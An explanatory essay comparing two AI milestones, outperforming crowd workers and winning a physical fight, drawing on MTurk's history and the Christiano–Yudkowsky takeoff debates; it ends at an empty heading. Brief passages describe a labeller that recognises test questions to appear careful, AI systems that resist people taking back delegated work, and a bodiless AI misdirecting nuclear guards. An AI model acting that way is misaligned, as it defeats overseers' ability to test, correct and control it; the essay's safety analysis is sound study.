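# Will AI be worth more than human crowd workers well before it can win a physical fight?

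## The claim and the two milestones it compares

One forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is that it will be worth more commercially than human crowd workers well before it can beat a person in a physical fight. A crowd worker does small tasks through an online platform, such as labelling images or transcribing audio, and earns a few cents for each. Some people expect many years between the two events. Others expect a short gap or none, or think the order depends on what counts as a fight.

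The comparison is odd, but it bears on a safety question, which is whether useful AI will arrive long before dangerous AI. If it does, engineers can learn from the failures of commercial systems while those failures still do little harm, and governments can draw on some experience when they write rules. If the two arrive close together, engineers and governments will miss most of that experience.

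The claim's origin is unclear, but the broader argument around it is easier to trace. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a discussion between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, and three outsiders, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. They don't mention crowd workers or physical fights, but they argue about whether commercial AI will give people a long time to practice before more powerful systems arrive. Karnofsky expected many chances for testing that did not yet exist to appear before anyone gave an AI a goal and let it act on its own. Amodei raised the possibility that many pieces of a powerful system would come first and that people could test them freely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said he would be much more optimistic if he expected AI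 disasters to grow gradually enough for people to plot them on charts. He instead expected commercial systems to stay well below human levels of abstraction until some system began to improve itself and jumped ahead.

Yudkowsky's picture is compatible with the claim as literally stated. Commercial AI could become worth more than crowd workers, stay harmless for twenty years and then be replaced by a kind of system that nobody had practised on. There would be a real gap between the milestones, but people would learn rather little during it. So the order of the milestones matters for safety only if the earlier systems resemble the later ones.

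Gradual takeoff is the view that powerful AI will arrive through many steadily more useful systems, while sudden takeoff is the view that it will arrive by a jump from weak systems to very strong ones. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual takeoff on the ground that someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a thing before anyone builds the thing itself. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, disagreeing about what happens before superintelligence exists. Gradual takeoff does not by itself imply that AI will be worth more than human crowd workers well before it can win a physical fight. Christiano expected the slightly worse AI to bring economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great, so that both kinds of power would rise together.

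### Crowd work and Mechanical Turk

The usual reference point for crowd work is Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace that Amazon opened in November 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. It grew out of a problem with duplicate product pages, tens of thousands of which appeared on Amazon's site after the company began to sell much more than books around the turn of the millennium. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mechanical Turk Revisited*, engineers tried to write software to find and remove the duplicates, gave up, and called the problem "insurmountable". Spotting a duplicate meant noticing small differences between pictures and between texts, which programs of the time could not do but people found trivial.

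An Amazon manager, Venky Harinarayan, patented a system for finding duplicates in the company's catalogue. A central computer would cut the catalogue into small portions, such as a hundred pages of can openers, and send each one over the internet to a person who would pick them out. Lilly Irani, a researcher who helped build a tool for MTurk's workers, notes that this spared Amazon the expense of hiring and managing large numbers of temporary staff, and that the company paid its checkers per product. The system worked well enough inside Amazon that Jeff Bezos decided to sell it to other businesses.

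Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera of Amazon describe several such jobs besides finding duplicates in ACM Queue. People settled conflicts between product data from different merchants, reported whether the text on scanned Japanese pages ran vertically or horizontally, and chose the best street photograph of a given business. Tasks like these came in millions and needed almost no context. The volume and kind of work also changed sharply from day to day, so a fixed staff would have suited it badly.

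A customer, called a "requester" on MTurk, first wrote the task as a self-contained question, such as whether a picture shows a dog. The requester chose a price of at least one cent, the qualifications a worker needed (such as the ability to read French) and the number of different workers who should answer. The requester then deposited enough to cover all the wages plus Amazon's fee, which was 10 percent in Barr and Cabrera's account and at least 20 percent by April 2019 according to Wikipedia's *Amazon Mechanical Turk*. The requester's own software loaded the questions onto the site, where workers browsed the tasks, accepted the ones they wanted and sent back answers.

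Requesters checked work mostly through repetition. A requester could put the dog question to five people and accept an answer once three of them agreed. For a translation, the requester could post a second task asking another worker to judge the first worker's text. Large requesters also slipped in questions whose answers they already knew, as Irani reports, and kept their own records of who got them right. When the requester approved the work, the worker received the money.

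The approval process gave requesters the advantage. According to Irani, they could reject work at their own discretion, pay nothing and still keep the rights to it, and Amazon did not require them to resolve disputes. This undercuts Barr and Cabrera's view that the advance deposit protected workers from requesters who would take the work and not pay. Pay was low even for approved work. IEEE Spectrum cites a December 2017 research paper that found a median wage of about $2 an hour, with only 4 percent of workers earning more than $7.25.

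These mechanics set the price that an AI system has to beat, which is higher than the advertised rate for a task. If five workers each get 10 cents for answering the same question, the requester pays 50 cents in wages and, at the original fee, 5 cents to Amazon. One reliable answer therefore costs 55 cents, not counting the time spent writing the task. A program that matched the majority's accuracy for 30 cents would be cheaper, even though 30 cents is three times what each worker gets. Speed also matters. Irani points out that a thousand MTurk workers could finish in a day what would take ten temporary staff a hundred days, but she adds that a day is still slow for a computer.

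Amazon's slogan for Mechanical Turk was "artificial artificial intelligence". AWS's *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2005) explains the idea as a reversal of roles. Normally a person asks a computer to do something and waits for the result, but here a computer program asks a person. The program made the request like any other call to a remote service, so a developer could write software that seemed to recognise objects in photographs when people were doing the recognising. The service was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton that also relied on a hidden human player.

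From the start, MTurk therefore listed tasks that AI could not yet do at a reasonable price. That makes it a sensible benchmark for commercial AI, but a shifting one, since requesters had good reason to stop posting a task once software could do it.

### Narrow AI and AGI

A narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task. A standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In the MIRI conversation, Steinhardt remarked that people could be confident Deep Blue would not build an army of tiny robots, even though it was opaque. Yudkowsky replied that this was because it modelled nothing beyond the chessboard and lacked the power to reason further.

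Bender (2026) complains that the term "artificial intelligence" has no precise definition and covers unrelated technologies, including protein-structure prediction, machine translation, automatic transcription and recommendation systems (software that predicts which items a user will want). So someone who says that "AI" has overtaken crowd workers may mean any of these.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual tasks a person can, though some definitions are based on employment, such as the ability to do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper, argues that researchers should replace AGI as their guiding aim with more specific goals. Forecasters can likewise choose more specific milestones. "Worth more than crowd workers" and "can win a fight" are both vague, but they are easier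 to make precise than "generally intelligent".

Neither milestone requires AGI. Narrow systems can label photographs and might be able to throw a punch. An AGI that met the definition above could still lose every physical fight, because the definition covers intellectual tasks and doesn't require a body.

### What would count as overtaking crowd workers

The crowd-work milestone is the point at which AI systems are worth more to those who pay than the crowd workers they could hire instead. There are at least three ways to read it:

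1. AI is the better buy for one kind of microtask, for instance transcribing clear speech.
2. AI is the better buy for most of the microtasks that requesters post.
3. AI systems are worth more in total than all crowd work put together.

The one-task reading is the easiest to satisfy, but satisfying it would show little about AI in general. The "most tasks" reading is closer to what people usually imagine, but it needs a fixed basket of tasks. If the basket is whatever requesters are currently posting, tasks drop out once software can do them well, and AI can improve for years without appearing to win. A basket drawn from MTurk's early days avoids this problem. Barr and Cabrera's list of uses would work. It includes podcast transcription, translation between English and French, image tagging, and deciding whether two photographs show the same face. It also includes marketing surveys, where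 the customer is paying for a real person's opinion. Even a very capable program's answer would be worth little there, which is a good reason to require "most" tasks rather than all.

Total value is a different kind of test, because the AI that earns the money need not do any crowd work. MIT Technology Review's *Pennies for Web Jobs* (2006), an early report on MTurk, named Google's PageRank (which ranks web pages by the links that point to them) and Amazon's recommendation system as two of the best-known applications of AI. If those count, AI may have been worth more than crowd workers before MTurk opened, but if only a general system counts, the date is decades later. Crowd workers also label much of the data that AI systems learn from, so they helped produce part of AI's value.

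### What would count as winning a fight

The fight milestone is reached when an AI system, acting on its own, can beat a person in a physical fight. This excludes teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. A remote-controlled machine that knocks somebody down shows that the hardware is strong enough, but not that software could control it in a fight.

In the most literal reading, the fighter is an unarmed robot, but its opponent could be an average adult or a trained boxer, and the robot could weigh 40 kilograms or 400. It also matters whether the person may walk away, because a heavy machine that can beat only an opponent who stands still has shown little ability to fight. Similarly, few people would say that a factory arm is fighting when it kills someone who steps into its path.

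Armed and unarmed fights need separate dates, because we should expect AI to win a fight much earlier if an armed drone counts as a fighter. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, and it can kill without balance or a strong grip.

On the broadest reading, the physical milestone requires no robot, only a general AI that could cause physical harm by any means. Steinhardt gave an example in the MIRI conversation, while the group was discussing a hypothetical planning system modelled on Google Maps. Such a system, without a body, might arrange for everyone who guards a nuclear stockpile to be in the wrong place at a critical moment.

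"Physical fight" most naturally suggests the unarmed robot, but the worry about safety is much more about weapons and harm done through computers or other people. A robot that can win a wrestling match may be no great threat to a society with locked doors and police, while an AI without a body may be a serious threat if it can sabotage a power station. So if AI reaches the unarmed milestone decades after the crowd-work milestone, it does not follow that people have decades to learn.

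### How long is "well before"?

A forecast that one thing will happen "well before" another is hard to test without a minimum gap. Let *C* be the year of the crowd-work milestone, *F* the year of the fight milestone and *N* the smallest gap in years that counts as "well before". The claim is then that *F* − *C* ≥ *N*. Suppose, for illustration, that *N* is ten and *C* is 2020. Any fight milestone before 2030 would refute the claim. If no AI had beaten a person by the start of 2030, the claim would be confirmed, even though *F* would still be unknown.

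The choice of *N* should depend on what people are supposed to do with the time. A few years might be enough to test commercial components one by one, as Amodei had in mind, but far too little for some of the research discussed in the same conversation. Yudkowsky guessed that a question-answering AI with no goals of its own might take 50 more years of work than a safe goal-directed system. A ten-year gap would therefore be long for the testing but short for that research, so two people could agree on both dates and still disagree about whether the claim was true.

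## The case that useful commercial AI comes long before AI that can fight

The first argument for a long gap is that customers will pay for software that does only part of a job, so developers can sell it years before it can do the whole job. Suppose a company has 1,000 photographs to label and pays crowd workers 55 cents for each reliable answer, or $550 in all. Now suppose a program costs one cent per photograph, labels 600 of them reliably and flags the other 400 as too hard. The company would pay $10 for the program and $220 for crowd workers to label the 400, saving $320.

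A fight doesn't divide up like this. A robot that keeps its balance but can't get out of the way of a kick has some of the abilities it needs, and it still loses. Some of those abilities have buyers of their own, since a warehouse will pay for a machine that stays upright and grips boxes. But hardly anyone needs a machine that combines them well enough to beat a person unarmed. (Armed machines are another matter, because armies will pay for partial ability too.)

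### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds something, someone will build a slightly worse version of it. This is a general form of the argument from demand, and it applies when many people are trying to build the thing and the worse version is almost as good.

He also argued from investors' incentives. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could only transform the world, because its owners would have earned extraordinary profits for those six months. The more powerful system could come first only if every investor had passed up that opportunity.

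By this argument, AI should be useful for labelling photos long before it can win an unarmed fight. Many companies want labels, and a labeller slightly worse than the best is worth nearly as much. Few people are trying to build a robot fighter, and a fighter slightly worse than its opponent loses.

However, Christiano's reasoning does not imply that fighting robots will come late. A standard objection is that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants, so a small change in design can produce a huge jump in ability. He replied that evolution was not selecting for that kind of usefulness, but developers will be. He expected the qualities they work on to improve steadily, while the qualities they ignore can change very fast. Almost all developers ignore unarmed combat, so skill at it could stay near zero for decades and then appear within a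 year or two as a by-product of better warehouse robots. The argument from demand therefore gives good grounds for expecting useful labelling software early, but much weaker grounds for predicting when AI could win a fight.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky rejected an earlier step in the argument, the claim that a system with nearly all of the technology must have nearly all of the effect.

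### The output test

To make "gradual takeoff" testable, Christiano defined it by world output, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year. He predicted that output would complete a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. He expected the same pattern at slower speeds, with an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling. These doubling times correspond to the following rates of steady growth:

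| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row is roughly the pace of growth in recent decades. As Christiano describes sudden takeoff, annual growth would jump from 3 percent to 3,000 percent with no period at 30 percent in between. He himself expects the economy to pass through the middle rows, when people could see that something very unusual was happening. He chose output as his measure because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantage.

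AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff with the categories used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. An economy that doubled in four years and then again in one would count as gradual for Christiano but only as moderate for Bostrom.

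History gives the test some support. AI Impacts looked for times when the world economy doubled without first completing a doubling that took four times as long. It found some between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, but none in the roughly 6,000 years since. Estimates of world output for most of that period are very rough, though, and none of the growth came from machines that could do research themselves.

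AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly finds a low base rate of large jumps in progress for technology in general. But it deals separately with cases where a measure first rises above zero, since every measure does that once. A robot's record of wins against people is such a measure, so the low base rate is little evidence of how abruptly the first win will come.

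A larger gap between the output test and the claim about crowd workers is that the claim could be true without the economy showing either kind of takeoff. If software did every online task for almost nothing while people still did all the building, farming and nursing, AI would have passed the crowd-work milestone by a wide margin, and no robot could fight. But output might never double in four years, because most of what people buy would cost about as much as before.

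Christiano's forecasts suggest how long a gap his view allows. In 2021 he told Daniel Filan, host of an AI safety interview podcast, that the chance of AI making most human work much faster was 5 to 10 percent within ten years, about 25 percent within twenty and 50 percent within forty. But once AI had doubled human productivity, he expected it to make human labour obsolete within another one to five years. His reason was that the cost of running a given AI system halves in about a year. That matters little while AI does a small share of the work, but once AI systems replace workers, halving their cost is roughly like doubling the workforce.

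On this timeline, AI should overtake crowd workers long before it doubles everyone's productivity, because microtasks are a tiny part of all work. Machines that had made even manual labour obsolete could presumably win a fight. The gap between the two milestones could easily run to decades on Christiano's middle estimates, but most of it would fall while AI was still fairly weak. The stretch from very useful AI to AI that outclasses people at everything would last a few years. Christiano wasn't certain of even that much warning, and Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that he still gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three.

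### Progress through many specialised systems

A long gap is also more likely if AI improves through many separate systems. Labelling software could then mature without bringing a fighting robot any closer.

The economist Robin Hanson defended this picture of progress in a debate with Yudkowsky on their blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It spends millions improving them in private and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

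The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team to do this, and in 1968 he showed computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email, decades before most people used them. If rapid self-improvement by a small group were ever going to work, this looked like a good candidate. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up.

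Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few big ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. He therefore doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software. Christiano holds a similar view. In another of his 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky, he said that small ideas rarely have a big impact without a lot of further work.

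If Hanson is right, an ability improves fastest where it has many users. Companies that buy millions of labels will find thousands of small faults in labelling software and pay someone to fix them, while robot fighters have no comparable customer base. This extends Hanson's argument, which was about whether one team could pull far ahead of everyone else. He thought a large lead was more likely when quality depended on a few crucial design choices, and less likely when competitors could learn from one another's work. Neither condition determines which skill AI will master first. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools contributed too little to their own improvement to be a fair comparison.

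An essay on the website Reducing Suffering uses a simple model to explain why overall progress should be smooth even when individual components improve suddenly. In the model, the world economy has 100 equally important components. If a breakthrough multiplies one of them by ten and the other 99 stay the same, the total rises by only 9 percent. The essay contrasts this with flight and nuclear weapons, where a few fairly simple principles of physics allowed a sudden leap in performance. The model works well for the total commercial value of AI but much less well for fighting, which is a single component and could be the one that improves suddenly.

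In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a growing collection of specialised services, each of which performs some task. Companies already sold translation, image recognition and speech recognition in this way. Even the AI in a self-driving car, which might look like a single agent, provides services such as perception and planning to the rest of the vehicle. Drexler expected developers to automate more and more tasks, including AI research itself, until the services together could do whatever a general intelligence could do.

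Translation was his main example of a service that could be extremely capable and still safe. The system takes in one text, puts out another, and then stops. A superb translator would need to know a lot of history, chemistry and engineering, but if developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would use this knowledge only to translate and would not need long-term plans.

Drexler concluded that high-level services would arrive before AGI agents, which are general systems that pursue their own goals. Anyone with the technology to build such an agent could build the services more easily, and the agent would add little that customers wanted. This is the closest claim in the literature to the view that commercial AI comes long before dangerous AI. But wrestling could also be a service. Drexler's model does not depend on the order in which AI takes over particular research tasks, and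 nothing in it implies that labelling must come before fighting. He also observed that markets and battlefields both reward quick reactions, which gives people a motive to hand tactical control to AI despite the risks.

The idea of thousands of separate systems fits AI somewhat less well now. Developers train large language models on enormous quantities of text and use the same model to translate, summarise, write code and describe pictures. Yudkowsky had already used GPT-3, an early model of this kind, as an argument against Hanson in his exchange with Christiano. Drexler's account holds up better because he defined a service by the task it performs and didn't specify the system behind it, so one model can supply a hundred services. Sharing a model still matters for the length of the gap, since an improvement that helps with labelling may also help a robot plan its next move.

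### Mistakes in labelling and mistakes in fighting

Microtasks also have the advantage that a customer can repair bad answers by buying more of them. Take a labeller that gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a dog. The customer collects three labels and goes with the majority. If the labels are independent, so that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong. With *p* as the chance that a single label is wrong, this has probability

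3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

So three votes cut the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. With five votes the majority is wrong when three, four or five labels are wrong:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≈ 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0086.

That is less than 1 percent. The customer pays five times the price and gets a very accurate answer from a mediocre labeller, without anyone having to improve the labeller.

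A robot in a fight gets only one attempt to block each punch, so it can't take the majority of five. Suppose a fight consists of 20 moves and any wrong move loses it. A robot with the labeller's 10 percent error rate would get through about 12 percent of fights (0.9²⁰). To get through nine in ten, it would need an error rate of about half a percent per move.

This picture is too harsh on the robot, because real fighters often make mistakes and still win. The outcome depends on how often the robot makes a losing mistake compared with its opponent. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of making a losing mistake in every exchange, and nothing happens when both make one at once. The robot then wins half its fights. Against a better opponent, who makes a losing mistake only 2 percent of the time, it wins about 16 percent. So a fight does tolerate error, but how much depends on the opponent, and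 the robot can't make up for a high error rate by spending more, as a customer buying labels can.

The argument from voting also has a weak point, because it assumes that voters make errors independently. That assumption is most plausible for crowd workers, who are different people with different habits, although a badly written question or a blurred photograph can mislead all of them. It is much less plausible for AI, because five copies of one model, given the same picture and set to return their most likely answer, will all return the same label. The error rate then stays at 10 percent however many votes the customer buys.

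Some variation between the copies doesn't help much if most of their errors have a common source. Suppose the model always gets the same 8 percent of pictures wrong, perhaps because it mistakes wolves for dogs, and random slips on the other pictures bring its total error rate to 10 percent. A majority vote of three copies then gets about 8.1 percent wrong, compared with 2.8 percent if all the errors were independent. Adding more votes can't bring the rate below 8 percent. A customer who wants the full benefit has to mix models that fail on different pictures, or send some of the work to people.

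That reduces the advantage of microtasks but doesn't remove it. The customer has time to compare answers, test the system on questions with known answers, and throw out a bad batch before it does any damage. Many customers can also tolerate a few wrong labels. A shop that mislabels one photograph in fifty has a slightly worse search page. Errors matter much more in some small online tasks, such as transcribing the dose in a doctor's notes, so the argument from error tolerance applies to most microtasks but not all.

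### Moravec's paradox

The remaining argument is Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child.

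Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has refined the senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years, building great skill into parts of the brain that we aren't aware of using. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy only because we don't notice the difficult part. Abstract reasoning is very recent, and people find it hard because evolution has had little time to make them good at it. We can't infer from that difficulty how much computation it needs.

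If this is right, it affects both fighting and commercial work. Fighting is old, and animals that were bad at it tended to leave fewer descendants, so a robot fighter competes with people at something they are good at. Our ancestors gained nothing from being good at tasks like comparing a hundred pages of can openers. People get bored and distracted doing such work, so a program only has to do better than a bored worker.

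But Moravec's paradox fits the crowd-work side of the claim less neatly. Recognising a dog in a photograph is perception, one of the evolutionarily old skills that Moravec thought would be hard for machines. Someone who accepted the paradox when Mechanical Turk opened should have expected image labelling to stay hard for machines for a long time, perhaps as long as fighting. The paradox therefore supports a long gap only if it applies much more strongly to movement than to perception. That may well be true, but it is a narrower claim than Moravec's, and the evolutionary explanation doesn't support it, because animals have been seeing for about as long as they have been chasing one another.

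A more general objection is that the paradox is a loose generalisation rather than a law. It gives no measure of difficulty and no dates. It also draws attention to the striking cases and away from the many tasks that people and computers both find easy, such as telling which of two short words is longer, and those that neither can do, such as forecasting the weather a year ahead. And a skill's evolutionary age is a poor guide to when machines acquired it. Language is far younger than vision, yet fluent machine translation took decades.

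An alternative explanation is that machines learn fastest where data is plentiful. The internet holds vast numbers of photographs and sentences, but few records of the forces on a wrestler's hands and feet. This would also explain why AI got good at perception before movement. The gap may last for decades if movement is inherently difficult, but if the problem is a shortage of data, a company could close the gap by spending enough on robots and simulations. Drexler points out that developers of self-driving cars could pool millions of miles of driving experience a day. A large fleet of working robots would similarly pool experience of balance and grip, which could also be used to train a robot fighter.

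### Practising safety on commercial systems

People who accept these arguments expect safety methods to get a long trial on commercial systems. Drexler gives the fullest account of how. In his model, developers build a product for a specific purpose, and it doesn't keep rewriting itself in use, so they can test it extensively before release, monitor it afterwards, and send out a corrected version. He expects researchers to keep finding surprising behaviour and to learn to prevent it or put it to use. He also proposed training models on everything from news reports to advice columns to predict what people would approve of. Those predictions could provide common-sense limits for other AI systems. If capable services come first, some of them could provide security against the riskier agents that come later.

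Engineers can try some of this on labelling at little expense. They can borrow the hidden test questions that requesters used on MTurk, send doubtful cases to a person, and give a new system a small share of the work before trusting it with the rest. These methods catch honest mistakes, but they would be much less useful against a system that could recognise the test questions and take care only with those. Engineers get no practice with that problem from a labeller that has no reason to deceive anyone. Drexler also warned that AI services could empower bad actors and make it easier to build a dangerous agent.

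Christiano also expected gradual progress and still thought it could end badly. In the interview with Filan, he compared AI systems that don't try to do what people want to bad employees, and imagined ten of them for every human. Companies and governments would hand work to these systems because nothing else was as efficient, and by the time people noticed that things were going wrong, the systems might be able to stop them from taking the work back. On this account, the time for practice runs out when people have delegated too much to reverse it, and that could happen before any robot can win a physical fight.

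## The case that the gap is short or does not exist

The arguments for a long gap depend on AI gaining abilities a few at a time, starting with the ones customers want most. Yudkowsky thinks a great many abilities could arrive together. In that case, a single system might become good at both labelling data and fighting within months.

### The threshold argument

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution, an objection that Christiano tried to answer. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for chipping hand axes, carrying water and outwitting one another, and none of them had more children because they understood metallurgy. Yet much the same brains were later good enough for nuclear engineering. Yudkowsky concluded that AI developers may also find a fairly small change that makes AI capable in many fields at once.

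Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that each gain in intelligence did not take evolution vastly more effort than the one before. If it had, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it took less than ten times as long. He called this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also pointed out that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could do the equivalent by acquiring more processors or rewriting its own software, so he expected its abilities to grow much faster than ours have.

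To show how a smooth change can have an abrupt effect, he described the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile gave rise to an average of *k* new neutrons. The reaction died away if *k* was below 1 and grew if it was above 1. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time until *k* reached 1.0006. The neutrons then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken less than two seconds.

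Yudkowsky was careful to say that he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. But the sums apply to anything that feeds on its own output. Suppose that each improvement to an AI enables it to find *k* more improvements of the same size. As long as *k* is below 1, a single improvement by the programmers leads in the end to

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

improvements in total. That is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. At 1 the total has no limit. Yudkowsky sketched three futures along these lines. With *k* below 1, AI research runs into rapidly diminishing returns and life goes on much as before. With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, a view that he attributed roughly to Hanson. With *k* well above 1, a single system improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

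He uses this to answer Christiano's principle that a slightly worse version comes first. An AI with *k* at 0.9 may well come before one with *k* at 1.1, and its designers may have had nearly all the same ideas, but its effect on the world is far smaller.

The sums also give Christiano some support. The total climbs from 2 to 10 to 100 before *k* reaches 1, and people would surely notice a hundredfold return on their research. Whether they'd have time to respond depends on how quickly *k* rises. If it took ten years to get from 0.5 to 1, the world would see increasingly useful systems for years, but hardly anyone would see anything if it took a week. Christiano wrote in *Takeoff speeds* that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the mediocre one might come only a month before, or an hour. Neither of them had a measurement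 of anything like *k*.

They also disagreed about what evolution shows. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for economic usefulness and developers will be, which is a reason AI might take a smoother path than our ancestors did. Yudkowsky answered that the human case is evidence about which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Evolution adds a modest number of genes at a time, so some modest addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must bring a huge range of new abilities. Developers could find such a design before they had finished making money from lesser ones.

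I think this establishes less than Yudkowsky wanted. One example shows that abilities can widen suddenly, but not how often that happens or whether developers will see more gradual improvement first. Christiano expected they would. He argued that if the ability to learn anything is so useful, developers will accept slower, more expensive AI to get it early, and the first AI to have it will be weaker than a person. Yudkowsky found that very plausible, but didn't think it would give the world several years, because the same AI might also have superhuman skill at anything with a large dataset.

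That last point also weakens the threshold argument for a short gap. Yudkowsky described the AI of 2021 as memorising many shallow patterns in any field with enough data. Microtasks such as tagging photographs are shallow and have plentiful data, so by his description AI might overtake crowd workers well before it crossed any threshold. He allowed, for instance, that somebody might sell a superhuman translator for six months before the end of the world. The threshold argument is a reason to expect AI to progress quickly from being fairly general to doing nearly everything, including fighting. To argue for a short gap between the two milestones, you also need a reason to think AI would not be worth more than crowd workers until it was close to the threshold.

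More recent versions of the view have the same limitation. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement in the next two to ten years and emerge able to do things that its critics now call impossible. This prediction is about how close together later abilities will arrive, and it leaves open how much AI will have earned by then.

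### Why sales might lag behind ability

The crowd-work milestone could come late if useful AI doesn't get to market. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave several examples of what could stop it. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting it approved, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make almost no difference. Flawless machine translation wouldn't remove most barriers to international trade. Self-driving cars are worth little without permission to use the roads. He also asked why people didn't open the borders and build houses if they were so keen to double the economy.

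He also expected prototypes to be far ahead of products, because a research team gets something working once, on its own machines, long before anyone has made it cheap and reliable enough to sell. The team might also keep quiet if its system could nearly do something decisive, since a demonstration would attract unwelcome attention and gain very little.

The definitions of the two milestones make this argument a bit stronger than it looks. A robot reaches the fight milestone as soon as it wins, even if it is the only one of its kind and cost a hundred million dollars, whereas an AI labeller reaches the crowd-work milestone only when a customer can get better value from it than from people. This shortens the gap, because the robot can be a prototype while the labeller has to be a competitive product.

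But the delays Yudkowsky described mostly apply to products like vaccines, and crowd work is almost the opposite case. Nobody needs a licence to label a photo. Requesters on MTurk already sent out their tasks by software, so many of them could replace the workers by doing little more than changing where the software sends each task. Some would hesitate because of privacy or habit, and some would want to see a few months of good results first, but it's hard to see any of this taking a decade.

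Secrecy could also make the gap look longer than it is. A company has every reason to sell a model that labels photographs well, because such a model frightens nobody. If the company hides any abilities, it will hide the frightening ones, such as winning a physical fight. The public would then hear about the labeller at once and about the fighter much later.

Christiano accepted a version of the point about delay. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started. The delayed progress would come all at once. He and Yudkowsky agreed that barriers can turn gradual progress into a jump, but disagreed about how many such barriers there would be where it mattered.

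### Crowd work as whatever software can't do yet

There is another route to a late milestone, which starts from the fact that requesters stop posting a task once software can do it.

Suppose that requesters post 1,000 kinds of task, none of which software can do. Each year software learns to do 100 of them, and requesters replace those with 100 new kinds that it can't do. After nine years software has learned 900 kinds of task but still can't do any on the current list. The share it can do starts to rise only when requesters can no longer think of enough tasks that people do better. By then, an AI would have to be able to read, look, listen, follow new instructions and use common sense to fill in whatever the requester forgot to mention. It would already be close to general. If so, by the time AI is worth more than crowd workers, it may be nearly ready to do everything else.

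This is a good argument against one reading of the milestone. It does not apply if the milestone is defined by a fixed basket of early MTurk tasks, because the software in the example would have mastered hundreds of them.

Even if we use the current list, there's a further difficulty. Microtasks take seconds or minutes, so an AI that can do all of them need not be able to carry out a plan that takes months, or to stand up. To conclude that it could soon win a fight, we need two more assumptions. One is that whatever made the AI good at so many short tasks would also make it quick to learn to control a body, and the other is that somebody had already built a body capable of fighting. The first assumption is the threshold argument again. Yudkowsky did have an example of abilities arriving together, because he thought a whole range of them had seemed to appear at once in GPT-3, but they were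 all abilities to do things with text.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano could bet on

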